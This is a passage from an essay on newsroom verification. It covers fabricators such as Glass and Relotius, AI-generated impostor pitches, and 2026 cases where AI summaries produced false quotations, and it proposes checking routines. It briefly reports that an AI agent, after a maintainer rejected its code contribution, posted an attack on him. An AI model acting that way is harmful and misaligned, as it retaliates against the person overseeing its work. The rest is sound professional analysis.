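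Whole publications can also supply false credentials. Tobitt quotes Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, admitting that until May 2026 it published under bylines that didn't identify real people, some with invented qualifications. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes "Geneviève Tremblay", Quebec correspondent of a site called We News, who reported several stories a day. When The Canadian Press looked into We News, all of the site's reporters and editors were sending out error messages.

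Cooke's biography had spread in a similar way. She filled in a form, the *Post* passed it to the Pulitzer committee, and the AP sent it to newspapers, each relying on the one before. The *Blade* caught the false claims because it had its own information about her.

### Remedies and what they cost newcomers

In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reports hearing at a conference that *Science* now insists on a video call with every journalist. Other delegates described asking callers to touch their faces and show the back of the monitor, to rule out an AI filter. A video call would probably have stopped the person impersonating Caroline Williams, since editors could have compared the caller with the real Williams. Goldiee agreed to a video call with Hune-Brown, but switched to audio at the last minute and hung up after about five minutes.

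Video calls are less effective at catching a real person who has done no reporting. Krichel (2026), in *Who’s Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*, describes three nearly identical pitches that reached the Canadian site The Tyee within three minutes. One sender appeared on camera and said that he lived in Nigeria and had no plans to speak to any sources. *Undark*, a science magazine, managed only a voice call with the sender of an elaborate pitch about the Vietnam War, but that was enough, because she didn't know the material in it. In both cases, asking questions was more useful than confirming that the person was real. But questions can also fail, as they did when Woodward asked Cooke in person about Jimmy and came away convinced.

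Looi's team plans a lighter check that uses a second channel besides email, chosen to suit the journalist. The choice matters for catching impostors, because someone posing as Williams could supply a phone number as easily as an email address. The contact details need to come from an independent source, such as a colleague who already knows the person.

Contacting sources tests the reporting more directly. It exposed Goldiee, and it would very likely have exposed Blanchard, because nobody could find the people Blanchard named. The Local now asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, which give editors a place to start checking. But contacting sources does not replace checking the writer, because the scientists who answered the false Caroline Williams by email could have confirmed that "Caroline Williams" had contacted them.

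Hune-Brown also wants to meet more young writers for coffee before they pitch. That favours people who live near the editor, and it takes time that small publications may not have. Neither he nor Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's *National Observer*, has publicly invited pitches since their close calls. Thomson told Krichel that he is now far more sceptical of writers he doesn't know and no colleague has recommended. *Nature*'s features editor, Brendan Maher, said much the same about anyone new who approaches him.

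A good pitch used to help new writers because it took effort. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes research on an online freelance marketplace where AI made it trivial to tailor an application to every job. Buyers can learn little about an applicant from an application that anyone can produce in seconds. Editors then fall back on friends, famous journalism schools and old bylines, and an honest beginner may have none of these.

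Editors can avoid some of this burden by checking identity after choosing an idea but before assigning it. Fifteen-minute calls with the senders of 100 pitches would take 25 hours. Calling only the five whose ideas the editor wants would take 75 minutes, and would be much easier on honest newcomers than closing the inbox to them. Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers verify themselves once. This would save many calls, but one mistaken approval could lead every publication that used the portal to accept an impostor as verified.

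### Tracing a claim to an origin

When a language model writes a draft, there is no author to meet for coffee, and the reporter who submits it may be only its first reader. The identity check therefore has to move from the writer to the claim. *A reviewer must be able to trace a claim to an identifiable origin outside the text.*

An identifiable origin is a person, recording, document or set of measurements that the reviewer can name and reach. Coleman found Cooke's memo convincing, but a language model could write a similar one in seconds, including details like the rubber plant. An expert's opinion that the details are plausible doesn't identify their origin either.

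The original source must also have been in a position to know. If an AI draft puts the pool's repair bill at $2.3 million and cites a news site, the reviewer should trace the figure back to the engineer's estimate. Five articles that copied the figure from one another count as one original source at most.

Sometimes a reviewer can't see where a claim came from, as when a reporter has a confidential source. Green's answer, that someone with the power to stop publication has to know who the source is and be able to check, still applies. If nobody can, the newspaper cuts the claim. A newspaper that follows this rule will lose some true stories, including a few that people took risks to tell. Cutting an unsupported sentence from a model's draft usually loses less, because nobody confided it to the model and a reporter can still look for someone who knows.

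## Checking quotations against their source

Once a reviewer knows that a quoted speaker exists, they must find out whether the speaker said those words. In most newsrooms, that means checking the reporter's notes. This can catch an honest mistake, but a reporter who makes up a quotation can make up the notes too.

### Notes written for the checkers

Stephen Glass joined *The New Republic*, a political magazine in Washington, as an intern in 1995 and soon became an assistant editor. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) describes that job as in effect fact-checking, so he had learned how the checks worked before he set out to evade them. In June 1996 he invented a quotation from an unnamed source, and within two years he was inventing whole stories.

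Much of what outsiders know about Glass's method comes from a later court case, *In re Glass* (2014). The Supreme Court of California refused him admission to the bar, partly on the testimony of former colleagues, including Joseph Landau, who had checked his articles. Landau testified that the checkers rated Glass as unusually accurate because his notes were so thorough. When a fact had no support, Glass would promise to phone the source, and he soon came back with confirmation and some new material. Landau took this as a sign that the checking was working. Glass also put off the checking until the last minute, so that it was rushed and nobody could do it face to face.

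Landau was comparing two documents that Glass had written, so agreement between them showed only that Glass had copied his fabrications accurately. An honest reporter with a messy notebook would probably have looked worse under the same check.

Some of Glass's inventions also left a checker with no source but Glass himself. A 1996 cover story about Washington taxi drivers described a passenger robbing a driver called Imran at knifepoint while Glass sat in the cab. The story gave Imran no surname, and he supposedly never called the police. Scocca (1998) pointed out in *Faking it* that this left Glass's own account as the only evidence, and wondered why the robber had left Glass alone. Glass had invented the driver, the robber and the robbery, but he did not admit it until he applied to the California bar.

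### How "Hack Heaven" came apart

In May 1998 *The New Republic* published Stephen Glass's "Hack Heaven", in which a 15-year-old breaks into the computers of a software company called Jukt Micronics, which then hires him. Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for *Forbes*'s website, Forbes Digital Tool, told Robertson he had assumed that the story was true and that he had failed to get it first. He and his editor wanted to write a follow-up, but he had none of Glass's notes to start from.

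So Penenberg looked for the company himself, and he lists his searches in *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (1998). Search engines found no website for Jukt Micronics, which was odd for a "big-time software firm". The California tax board told him that the company had never paid any taxes, the Secretary of State's office had no record of it, and it had no telephone listing in any of the state's 15 area codes. Its only mention in the news database Lexis-Nexis was in Glass's article.

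Penenberg and his colleagues then checked the story's other claims. Glass had written that Nevada officials ran radio advertisements begging companies not to hire hackers. Two police forces in the state, four of its largest radio stations and the city editors of both Las Vegas newspapers had never heard of these advertisements. Nobody at the FBI or the Justice Department knew of the two official-sounding computer-crime organisations in the story, and no hacker Penenberg could find had been to the hackers' conference it described.

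Like the *Post*'s managing editor in the Janet Cooke affair, Penenberg complains that it is hard to prove a negative, so he picked claims that would have left records with people Glass had no influence over. A missing record is strong evidence when a true claim would almost certainly have produced one. The searches were not fully independent, because trading under another name might keep a company out of both the phone listings and the tax rolls, but it would not explain what he found at the radio stations.

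Penenberg took his questions to Charles Lane, the editor of *The New Republic*. When Lane pressed Glass for proof, Glass fabricated it. According to the court, he spent a night at home making interview notes, business cards, newsletters, a voicemail box and a website for the company. The website carried criticisms of his article, Robertson reports, and the company's telephone number was his brother's mobile number. Glass had persuaded his brother to pose as a source.

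Lane got further with evidence that Glass had not made. The two of them went to the building in Bethesda, Maryland, where the hackers had supposedly met, and someone who worked there said that no such event had happened. Lane later confronted Glass about his brother. Glass then admitted that he had invented the story, and Lane fired him. (The court's opinion places "Hack Heaven" in *George*, another magazine Glass wrote for. Anyone can correct that by looking at the issue of *The New Republic* it ran in.)

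Tobitt reports that when the editors of *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, challenged several freelancers in 2025 over articles they suspected were AI-written, some of them sent false phone numbers and addresses for the people they had supposedly interviewed.

### What the magazine's review found and missed

*The New Republic* first told readers that three articles and part of a fourth were invented. Its fuller review then found 23 articles with at least some made-up material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles*. The total of 27 matches the court's figure for Lane's review of the 42 articles Glass wrote for the magazine. Most mixed fact and fiction.

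The review took Lane three or four weeks, and the magazine also paid for a private investigator, but the review still depended partly on Glass. Lane sent a list of suspicious passages to Glass's lawyer, who was to confirm the ones Glass accepted as fabricated. Years later, in his application to the California bar, Glass admitted to inventions in four articles that Lane had never suspected and in four more that Glass had previously defended. The taxi story was one of those he had defended. Another mocked the actor Alec Baldwin, whose representative had complained at the time, and Glass had rejected the complaint in the magazine. He eventually testified that all but "a handful" of the 42 articles contained fabrications, well above the earlier count of 27.

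Commonweal reported in a sceptical commentary that the magazine had promised to strengthen its fact-checking where it could, but that its editors saw little defence against deliberate deception. Lane told Robertson that fact-checking "is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind."

He was right about checking that begins with the writer's notes. But Penenberg had used a web browser, a news database and a telephone, all of which a checker at *The New Republic* could have used before the story ran. Penenberg told Robertson that his own editors would have asked which city the company was in and whether it was publicly owned. Such questions would not have helped with Imran. For a scene with no surname, no witness and no police report, an editor can ask for a recording or other evidence that the writer did not create, and cut the scene if there is none.

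### When an AI summary takes the place of the source

When a reporter pastes a chatbot's summary into her notes, a checker who compares her story with those notes is in Landau's position, even though the reporter isn't trying to deceive anyone. The quotation and the evidence for it both came from the model. In four cases from 2026, the writer could have opened the original but worked from something else.

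On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library. Shambaugh had turned down a contribution from an account he identified as an AI agent, which then posted an attack on him. The story quoted Shambaugh at some length and credited his blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that one quotation, about how hard it will become to separate human intent from machine output, appears nowhere on the blog. Shambaugh said he had never spoken to Ars Technica and had not said or written the words.

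Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, took responsibility, explaining that he had been ill and rushing and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of a direct quotation. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database that labels its own summaries as AI-generated, also mentions an experimental tool built on the coding agent Claude Code. By his account, the words went from the blog to ChatGPT, then into his working material, and then into the story inside quotation marks. The last step was the one to check, and because the story cited the blog, Edwards, his co-author or an editor could have opened it and searched for any few words of the quotation.

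On 14 April, *The New York Times* printed a story by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, that quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The story attributed the remark to a March speech, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The paper corrected the story on 1 May, explaining in an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026) that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. It replaced the quotation with his actual words from an April speech and added that he had not used "turncoats" in that speech.

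The tool itself seems to have supplied the quotation marks here, which makes this mistake easier to understand than Edwards's. The reporter would have seen nothing on the screen to show that she was reading a summary. In its note, the paper blames her for not checking what the tool returned, but only opening the March speech would have settled the matter. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* recounts that a reader questioned the quotation the day after publication.

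Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's fellow for "journalism and society". In March *NRC* published an investigation of his newsletter. *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes* (Stephens, 2026) reproduces a passage stating that 15 of 53 posts contained false quotations and that seven of the people he had quoted told *NRC* they had never made the statements. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that some quotations did not appear in the publications he had cited for them.

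Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, which he trusted to be accurate. The tools were ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google notebook tool, according to OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026). The error therefore entered when he read the summary instead of the report, and he could have caught it by checking the report before he wrote. According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one post attributed quotations to eight commentators from an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which none of them had appeared. Checking that issue's contents page would have been enough to reveal a problem.

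He apparently did this often, and random checks are good at catching frequent problems. An editor who picked five of the 53 posts at random and looked up every quotation in them would have had a better than four-in-five chance of including at least one of the 15 posts with false quotations. The check would have missed most of the false quotations, but finding one would have shown that the remaining posts needed checking too.

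In May the Danish daily *Berlingske* ran an article about a report by the country's economic advisers comparing the cost of cleaning polluted drinking water with the cost of banning pesticides. A journalist at a rival paper, *Information*, tried to find the three professors quoted in the article and could not trace two of them. The third name belonged to a real researcher, but he worked at a different university from the one given and had never spoken to *Berlingske*. The paper's editor, Tom Jensen, told *Berlingske* that the writer had used an internal AI tool against its guidelines (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*).

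The article also misquoted the report itself, and B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints the two versions together. In the article, the advisers state that water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The report's version includes the caveat "despite uncertainty in both estimates" mid-sentence. All 19 Danish words of the misquotation appear in the report in the same order, and the last 18 are consecutive. Someone who searched the report for the end of the sentence would have found an exact match, and would have noticed the missing caveat only by comparing the whole sentence.

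Checking the professors required a different method, calling each university. A web search for the third name would have found a real academic, which could easily have reassured a hurried editor.

Greger (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb* that an outside consultant then checked the writer's other articles from that year and found no more errors of this kind, only small unrelated ones in four articles. This looks like a single lapse, unlike the 15 posts at Mediahuis.

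The people who exposed these errors had no special access. Shambaugh knew his own blog, and the others used published material, a telephone or a search box. The writers could have made the same checks before publication.

### A procedure for quotations

The four cases suggest a routine short enough to use on deadline:

1. Keep the source record. Save the recording, transcript, email or web page, and note beside each quotation where in the record it comes from.
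2. Match the exact words, from the opening quotation mark to the closing one.
3. Check who was speaking, on what date and about what, and read the passage on either side.
4. Reject any quotation that has no match.

To apply the routine to the Poilievre quotation, the reporter first has to identify the speech. "A speech in March" is not enough to find a recording, so she needs the day and the place. If the tool can't supply them and she can't find them herself, she may have to end the check there and leave the quotation out of the story.

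If she finds the speech, she can search the transcript for "turncoats", the most distinctive word, before comparing the rest. In this case she would not have found the remark, because a machine had composed it. She might then reasonably try his other speeches, in case the tool gave the right words but the wrong date. But from 14 April a web search for the sentence could have led to the *Times* story, just as Penenberg's Lexis-Nexis search led back to Glass. A match counts only if the record is independent of the story under review and of anything copied from it.

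Without a match, the reporter has to remove the quotation. She could replace it with something Poilievre did say, as the *Times* eventually did. She could ask his office whether he had ever used the word, and the answer would be a new record. Or she could describe his views in her own words, if a speech or interview supports the description. The tool's summary can't support it, because the summary is itself in doubt.

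Ordinary software can do the second step, since finding a string of words in a document takes no judgement. A chatbot is a poor choice because its output sometimes describes checks that were never run, and even a check that is actually run can mislead. When CJR's writer tried to find the source of a quotation about "immersive knowledge", Google's AI overview pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the writer on a different subject.

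Checking six quotations at two minutes each takes twelve minutes, more than Quartz's AI-assisted reporter had for an entire story. A desk that works at that speed can publish fewer quotations, publish fewer stories, or skip the check. An approving editor has less to do if the reporter has put a link to the original beside each quotation.

Some quotations reported in good faith will fail an exact-match check. Reporters tidy up speech, and transcription software may get a word wrong, in which case the reviewer should play the recording. A translated quotation won't match its source word for word, so someone has to match the original words first and then check the translation.

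### What exact matching cannot catch

A quotation can mislead even when the speaker said every word of it. The columnist Stephen Maher described how the Canadian broadcaster CTV joined several clips of Poilievre speaking into one misleading quotation in September 2024, and later apologised. Each clip would have matched the tape, so the reviewer has to compare the whole quotation, including the joins, and hear what came before and after. Even then, a reviewer who has only the chosen passage can't tell whether it is typical of the interview. Commonweal's commentary on the Glass affair argued that a skilful writer can do almost as much damage with unrepresentative quotations as with invented ones.

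A paraphrase is even harder to check than a quotation because it has no exact words to search for. The reviewer has to break it into separate claims and look for something in the record that supports each. Vandermeersch said that he should have presented some of his quotations as paraphrases, but that would not have fixed the ones in CJR's article because, as its author pointed out, nobody had said anything for him to paraphrase. Removing the quotation marks would have left the false claims in place and made them harder to find.

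Comparing a quotation with its source is also reliable only if the source is honest. If Glass's brother had left a message on the voicemail box, a checker could have compared it with the article word for word and found no discrepancy. Checkers therefore have to confirm the speaker's identity first, and even a real speaker may be wrong about the facts.

### Whether to keep AI away from quotations altogether

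Newsroom rules mostly govern what AI may write. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) on the Shambaugh story restates the site's ban on publishing AI-generated material unless it is labelled and used for demonstration. Edwards insisted that he and his co-author had written the article's text themselves, and that may well be true of everything outside the quotation marks. He made his mistake earlier, while collecting material, and a reporter can easily think of that stage as research that a rule about publication doesn't cover.

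Other policies allow AI at that earlier stage if a person then handles the output. *Berlingske* requires journalists to work through the input from its AI tools, and Jensen said that the writer had plainly not done so. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which the student newspaper updated in July 2026, bans using AI to draft or edit but permits using it as a search engine. One newsroom leader interviewed by CJR hoped that AI could summarise transcripts of council and school board meetings so that reporters would know what to follow up with phone calls and their own reporting.

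There is a good argument for a stricter rule that bars reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they mean to attribute to a named source. A rule of "use it, but check" only works if reporters check, and those who most need to are ill, late or confident that the tool is accurate. An AI summary also looks like everything else in a reporter's notes, and under a ban the reporter doesn't have to remember which lines came from a machine.

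But a ban also works only if reporters obey it. Edwards and the *Berlingske* writer were both working under rules that their editors say they broke, and a further rule might not have stopped either of them. An editor who reads the finished story can't see whether the reporter used a chatbot on the source material. A full ban would also take away a useful tool, since a reporter with one evening to read a 300-page budget may miss the one remark that matters. And it wouldn't prevent people from misquoting sources themselves, which happened in newspapers long before language models.

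Reminders have the same weakness, and they can go to the wrong people. A staff member wrote the story that contained the Poilievre error. Pugliese reported in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* that the *Times* then emailed its freelancers about its AI policy, calling the email a periodic reminder.

The matching routine is easier to enforce than either kind of rule, because an editor can ask to see the record for a quotation without knowing how the reporter got it. The routine also allows a narrower use of AI that keeps most of the benefit, in which the tool can locate a passage without supplying the words to quote. For the pool story, a model could search the transcript of a three-hour council meeting and report that the engineer discusses the repair bill at one hour and 47 minutes. The reporter then plays the recording from that point and types what she hears. If the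 timestamp is wrong, she loses a few minutes, but no false quotation reaches her notes.

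## What a fact-checking department catches and misses

Checking quotations against their records verifies only the quoted words. A few magazines also employ people to check everything else. The German news weekly *Der Spiegel* has had a fact-checking department since the 1950s, and by 2017 it had 70 people, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. The department still let Claas Relotius's fabrications into print for years.

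### How checkers take a story apart

A checker who works line by line starts by marking every claim. Suppose the pool story contains the sentence "The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the 1961 pool rather than spend $2.3 million on repairs." The checker marks the vote, the day, the year and the sum, and looks for separate evidence for each. "Rather than" also implies that cost was the reason for the closure. This claim is easy to miss because it contains no name or number, and the council minutes may not settle it.

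Peter Canby's 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* describes how the department he ran chose its evidence. The checker first asks the writer how the piece came together, then collects the writer's sources and adds the department's own. If the writer relied on a geological report, the checker reads the report to see whether the writer understood it. Until the mid-1990s, writers handed over books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes. That changed after a long libel case in which a psychoanalyst accused the writer Janet Malcolm of fabricating quotations. A court cleared her in 1994, and the magazine began to ask all its writers for notes, tapes and transcripts.

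The checkers also phone the people in the story. They go over the facts in a quotation but never read the quotation aloud, because people who dislike how they sound tend to take back what they said. The checkers instead confirm the wording from the tape and the facts with the person. Canby wanted both whenever possible, since notes can be wrong. A call also gives people a chance to object while the magazine can still change the text.

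In *When Fact-Checking Meant Something*, Choi recalls doing this work in the 1990s. To check a review of the film *Showgirls*, she took a sheet of dialogue underlined in red to a midday screening in Times Square. She sometimes had only a few minutes on the phone to confirm what a reporter had spent months drawing out of a source, so she might start with harmless questions and work towards the painful ones.

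*Der Spiegel* relies more on specialists and archives. Many of its checkers have doctorates, and Digiday reports that their database was growing by 60,000 articles a week in 2017. When they had only half an hour, they started with dates, names, quotations and whether the sources were trustworthy. According to a 2008 University of Hamburg paper, the department made 1,153 corrections in a single weekly issue, though many were presumably small. *Newsweek* gave up its separate research department in 1996, and Poynter (2012) notes that the magazine made one of the worst errors in its history the following May. One error is weak evidence that the change did harm, though it is what an advocate of separate checkers would expect.

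Unlike *The New Yorker*'s checkers, *Der Spiegel*'s did not phone the people in a story. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) cites a spokesman who told *The Wall Street Journal* that the process did not include contacting an article's subjects.

Canby wants checkers to be diplomatic in disputes with the writer and to avoid obstructing publication, but he gives no formula for settling those disputes. He credits the magazine's editors with supporting the checkers. Some of *Der Spiegel*'s checkers described a rougher arrangement to the commission that investigated the Relotius affair, according to its final report, *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). One complained that, shortly before printing, editors quite often wanted facts bent until the text was "just about no longer wrong", to rescue a thesis that had come out of an editorial meeting.

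A claim can also change after the checker has finished. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts that a checker at *Time* once asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what kind of dog he had. Drucker, who had a lame, half-blind beagle, answered "hunting dog". The writer then described it as a ferocious German shepherd. A language model that polishes a text after the check can introduce the same kind of error, so the check has to come last, or someone has to compare the two versions.

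### Scenes that only the reporter saw

The commission consisted of one outside journalist and two from the magazine. Relotius declined through his lawyer to speak to them. The commission reported that the documentation department, as *Der Spiegel* calls its checkers, had about 80 people, some 50 of whom verified texts.

Those 50 worked in specialist groups, except on the society section, where Relotius wrote. The section specialised in reportage, meaning long narratives built from scenes. Since 2001 one checker, with a half-time assistant, had handled its stories whatever their subject or setting. He seldom consulted the specialists. Colleagues noticed that the manuscripts he checked were unusually "white", with hardly any corrections, and he settled so much in conversation that they could not tell what he had cleared.

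The department's rules also set a lower standard for reportage than for news, and limited the checking of places and social settings. This made some sense because, as Clemens Höges, later a member of the commission, argued, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, nobody can fully verify what a man in the desert did one night. But it also meant that the rules required less checking of scenes that left fewer traces.

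Relotius exploited this. He would ask the checker to recheck a minor point, and tell him to skip another because it had come from the local police. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to verify, he said he had seen it himself or had read the files on the spot. Checkers were also short of time. Der Spiegel's commission heard that reporters might spend weeks on a long story and leave the checkers four hours.

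On 11 November 2015, a reader who edited specialist magazines emailed the editor-in-chief's office a list of errors in "Blindgänger" ("Dud"), which he or she had found with a simple Google search. The Relotius story was about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman whose vase turned out to be a First World War shell. Rawlins was real, she had owned the shell, and she later confirmed that Relotius had emailed her and phoned her briefly. But Relotius had evidently copied many details from British newspapers, choosing the most dramatic. One was that the shell was still live when Rawlins called the police, which was false, and the reader wrote that this undermined the whole story.

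Secretaries forwarded the email the same day to the editor-in-chief, Klaus Brinkbäumer, and to Matthias Geyer, who ran the society section. The reader got no answer, and neither man asked the documentation department to look into it. Brinkbäumer vaguely remembered asking Geyer to reply. Geyer did not remember the email, though the magazine's IT staff were almost certain it had reached him.

"Blindgänger" also shows a weakness of checking against an archive. A checker who searched a press database could easily have found articles that agreed with Relotius, because he had copied them. A single phone call to Rawlins could have corrected the story.

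In April 2017 a crew from Spiegel TV, the magazine's television arm, went to Iraq and found one of the two boys in "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), Relotius's story about two brothers whom Islamic State had used for suicide attacks. The boy had a different name, was in a different prison and was apparently not the other boy's brother. Relotius came to the editing room and explained away the discrepancies. The crew did not think it was their job to pursue him, partly because they assumed that the documentation department had checked the story. The department's reputation had made colleagues less inclined to use the evidence they had against the story.

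### How Juan Moreno exposed him

In autumn 2018 the society section paired Relotius with Juan Moreno, an experienced freelancer, for a story called "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border"). Moreno followed migrants through Mexico, and Relotius was to describe an American militia that hunted them at the border. Schuler reports in *Telling it like it is* that the two men never met and spoke by phone only once. Moreno thinks not knowing Relotius helped him, because nearly everyone who knew Relotius liked him.

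On 14 November, after seeing the layout and its photographs, Moreno spent the night searching American media and found that the pictures did not fit the text. He sent what he had to the checker that evening, in confidence. The checker rang the next day and told him that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. (He later recalled that Moreno had also told him to throw the email away.)

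Moreno told Geyer on 16 November that Relotius's parts of the story were false. Geyer, by his account, replied that Moreno was executing either a colleague or himself. Moreno thought he had just lost his job. Two days later he sent his evidence in writing, and the section passed it to Relotius and asked for a response. Moreno did not see that response until 10 December.

Nobody at the magazine contacted the militia. Moreno was about to fly to the United States for the sports section, and he used the trip to drive some 700 kilometres from Las Vegas into Arizona, at his own expense, where he found Tim Foley, one of the men in the story. Foley did not recognise a photograph of Relotius, and on video he went through the story and rejected it detail by detail. On the same day, 30 November, *Der Spiegel* published a cover story on climate change with passages that Relotius had supposedly reported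 from the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

When his editors showed him the videos, Relotius showed them an email on his phone from Foley's wife that seemed to prove he had met her husband. Ullrich Fichtner, the incoming editor handling the matter, thought it strong enough to cast doubt on the videos. But Relotius had altered the email. In the original, Foley's wife asked how he could write about the militia without having been there. Moreno responded by having a friend open an email account with an address one digit different from that of another supposed militiaman and send the editors an absurd confession, to show them how easy such evidence was to make. On 13 December the magazine opened Relotius's work account and found the original email from Foley's wife, and he confessed the same day.

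### One story, claim by claim

The table sorts some of the claims in "Jaegers Grenze" by how a checker could have tested them. Someone at a desk with a database and a search engine could have checked the first four, but the last three rested on Relotius's word.

| Claim | What could test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A caravan of Central American migrants was heading for the United States | News reports and Moreno's own reporting | True |
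| The main militiaman was called Chris Jaeger | A *New York Times* story about the same man | His name was Chris Maloof |
| The photograph belonged to the events described | The photographer, Johnny Milano | He had taken it in 2016 |
| The men used particular code names | An American journalist's earlier undercover article | It contained similar names, including "Jaeger" |
| "Jaeger" had certain tattoos on his hands | A look at Maloof's hands | They did not match |
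| He had German forebears and a daughter addicted to drugs | A message to Maloof | He denied it |
| Relotius had been with the militia at the border | A message to Maloof or Foley | Neither knew him |

Moreno found the problems in the second, third and fourth rows in a night or so of searching, so a checker could have flagged them before publication through ordinary desk work, though it is less clear that one would have. Relotius could have explained a wrong name as a nickname, and the matching code names might even have reassured a checker, just as the British newspapers might have reassured one about the shell.

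The department's policy was to take the last three claims on trust, although they were no harder to test than the others. The whole story depended on whether Maloof knew Relotius, and Der Spiegel's commission pointed out that somebody could simply have written to Maloof and asked. He had a public Instagram profile, which Moreno included in his email of 18 November.

Relotius at first admitted to falsifying all or part of at least 14 stories, stol.it reported at the time. The documentation department and editors from several sections then rechecked everything he had written for the magazine and its website, about 60 texts. *The Relotius Scandal*, written three years later by Brigitte Fehrle, the commission's outside member, describes almost all of them as incorrect or even completely falsified, but gives no exact number. Like Stephen Glass, Relotius first confessed to much less than he had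 done.

### Error and deceit

Defenders of fact-checking departments usually say that they exist to catch mistakes, and that no reasonable amount of checking will stop a determined liar. Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute at Oxford made this case in an article the Bangor Daily News ran in the week the scandal broke. He argued that checkers at high-output publications often have no time to speak to sources again. Since fabrication is very rare, he saw little sense in redirecting all their effort towards catching it. He preferred that newsrooms contact some sources after publication, whether or not anyone had complained.

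Complete checking takes a lot of time. Canby and a colleague once spent two months checking excerpts from a book about the Vietnam War, working through the author's 25 filing cabinets, and found nothing to correct.

Checkers could phone a few people for each story without redirecting all their effort towards fraud, and the same calls would catch honest mistakes. Suppose a magazine runs 50 stories a week and its checkers phone three people for each, at 20 minutes a call. The calls would take 50 hours a week, or a little more than one extra full-time post. If time zones, interpreters and unanswered calls made the work take five times as long, it would require six or seven extra posts, a real increase for a department of 80.

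Another weakness in the defence is that deceit and error often look alike to a checker. When the department rechecked Relotius's texts, it found many plain factual errors that the checker had missed under the existing rules. The commission thought that these errors, taken together, might have changed how people judged his work. In January 2019 the heads of the department conceded that very careful checking could have given them clues to his deceit, if somebody had been sceptical of him to begin with.

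Graves is right that a liar adapts. Relotius registered false email addresses and Facebook accounts for people he had invented. If the checkers had phoned, he might have given them an accomplice's number, as Glass gave his brother's. Phoning helps only if the checker finds the number independently. Even so, Relotius would have needed a willing helper for each story, and it's hard to believe he could have kept that up for 60 stories.

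### What the commission proposed and what changed

The commission wanted reporters to keep complete research records. They would photograph the main people in a story, keep their contact details, and be able to prove they had visited the places described. For each interview, they would have either a recording or a version the interviewee had approved. Reporters would submit this material in good order to the documentation department and also keep it themselves for at least two years. An agreed rule had for years required writers to mark the source of each claim on the manuscript, but not everyone followed it, so the commission proposed that checkers refuse texts without these notes.

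Its most inventive proposal was for an app to pick a page number at random every Wednesday. The story on that page would get an extended check before publication. The checkers would ask for notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of everyone in the story, including any translator or driver.

Picking a page at random favours long stories, which is sensible because Relotius's were long. In a 120-page issue, a six-page feature would have a 5% chance of being picked. A reporter who faked every feature would have about a 40% chance of facing an extended check within the first ten features and about 95% within 60. The commission expected that someone like Relotius would know it was only a matter of time. Much of the benefit would come from deterrence, which doesn't work on a language model.

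A second draw would choose one story a week to go unchecked, so that every writer had to work as if nobody else would catch a mistake. Some staff suspected that having checkers made writers lazy. The commission also wanted an extended check before anyone entered a story for a major prize, and checks on job candidates' published work, using articles the candidates had not selected.

It recommended an ombudsman's office where readers and staff could take complaints when the usual channels failed them, as they had failed Moreno.

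*Der Spiegel* gave the society section's stories to specialist checkers immediately after the scandal. Fehrle reports that the magazine later adopted stricter rules for research, documentation and writing, and now requires reporters to document their work more fully and in a form that others can check. She doesn't mention the weekly draws, so it's unclear whether they ever took place. The magazine did set up the ombudsman's office, which consists of the head of the legal department, a checker and the head of news. All three work for the magazine, and a complaint about a missed error may concern the checker's own colleagues.

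There is little evidence that any of this worked. Fehrle thinks another Relotius is no longer really possible if people follow the rules, and that faking has at least become much harder, but she helped write the proposals and offers no figures. Even if no case has come to light since then, that wouldn't show the changes worked, because *Der Spiegel* also knew of no case in the years when Relotius was fabricating.

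### The checker who noticed

Before *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus" on 19 November 2014, its checker spent more than four hours on the phone with the main source, a University of Virginia student whom the story called Jackie. Sixteen days after publication, the magazine in effect withdrew her account. Columbia University's journalism school then investigated what had gone wrong, and its 2015 report appears in Columbia Journalism Review as *Rolling Stone's investigation*.

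Jackie had told the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, that seven men raped her at a fraternity party in September 2012 while her date, a lifeguard at the university pool, directed them. Police later found no substantive basis for the account in the article. Erdely had believed Jackie without checking what she said, and the Columbia investigators found no sign that Erdely had invented anything.

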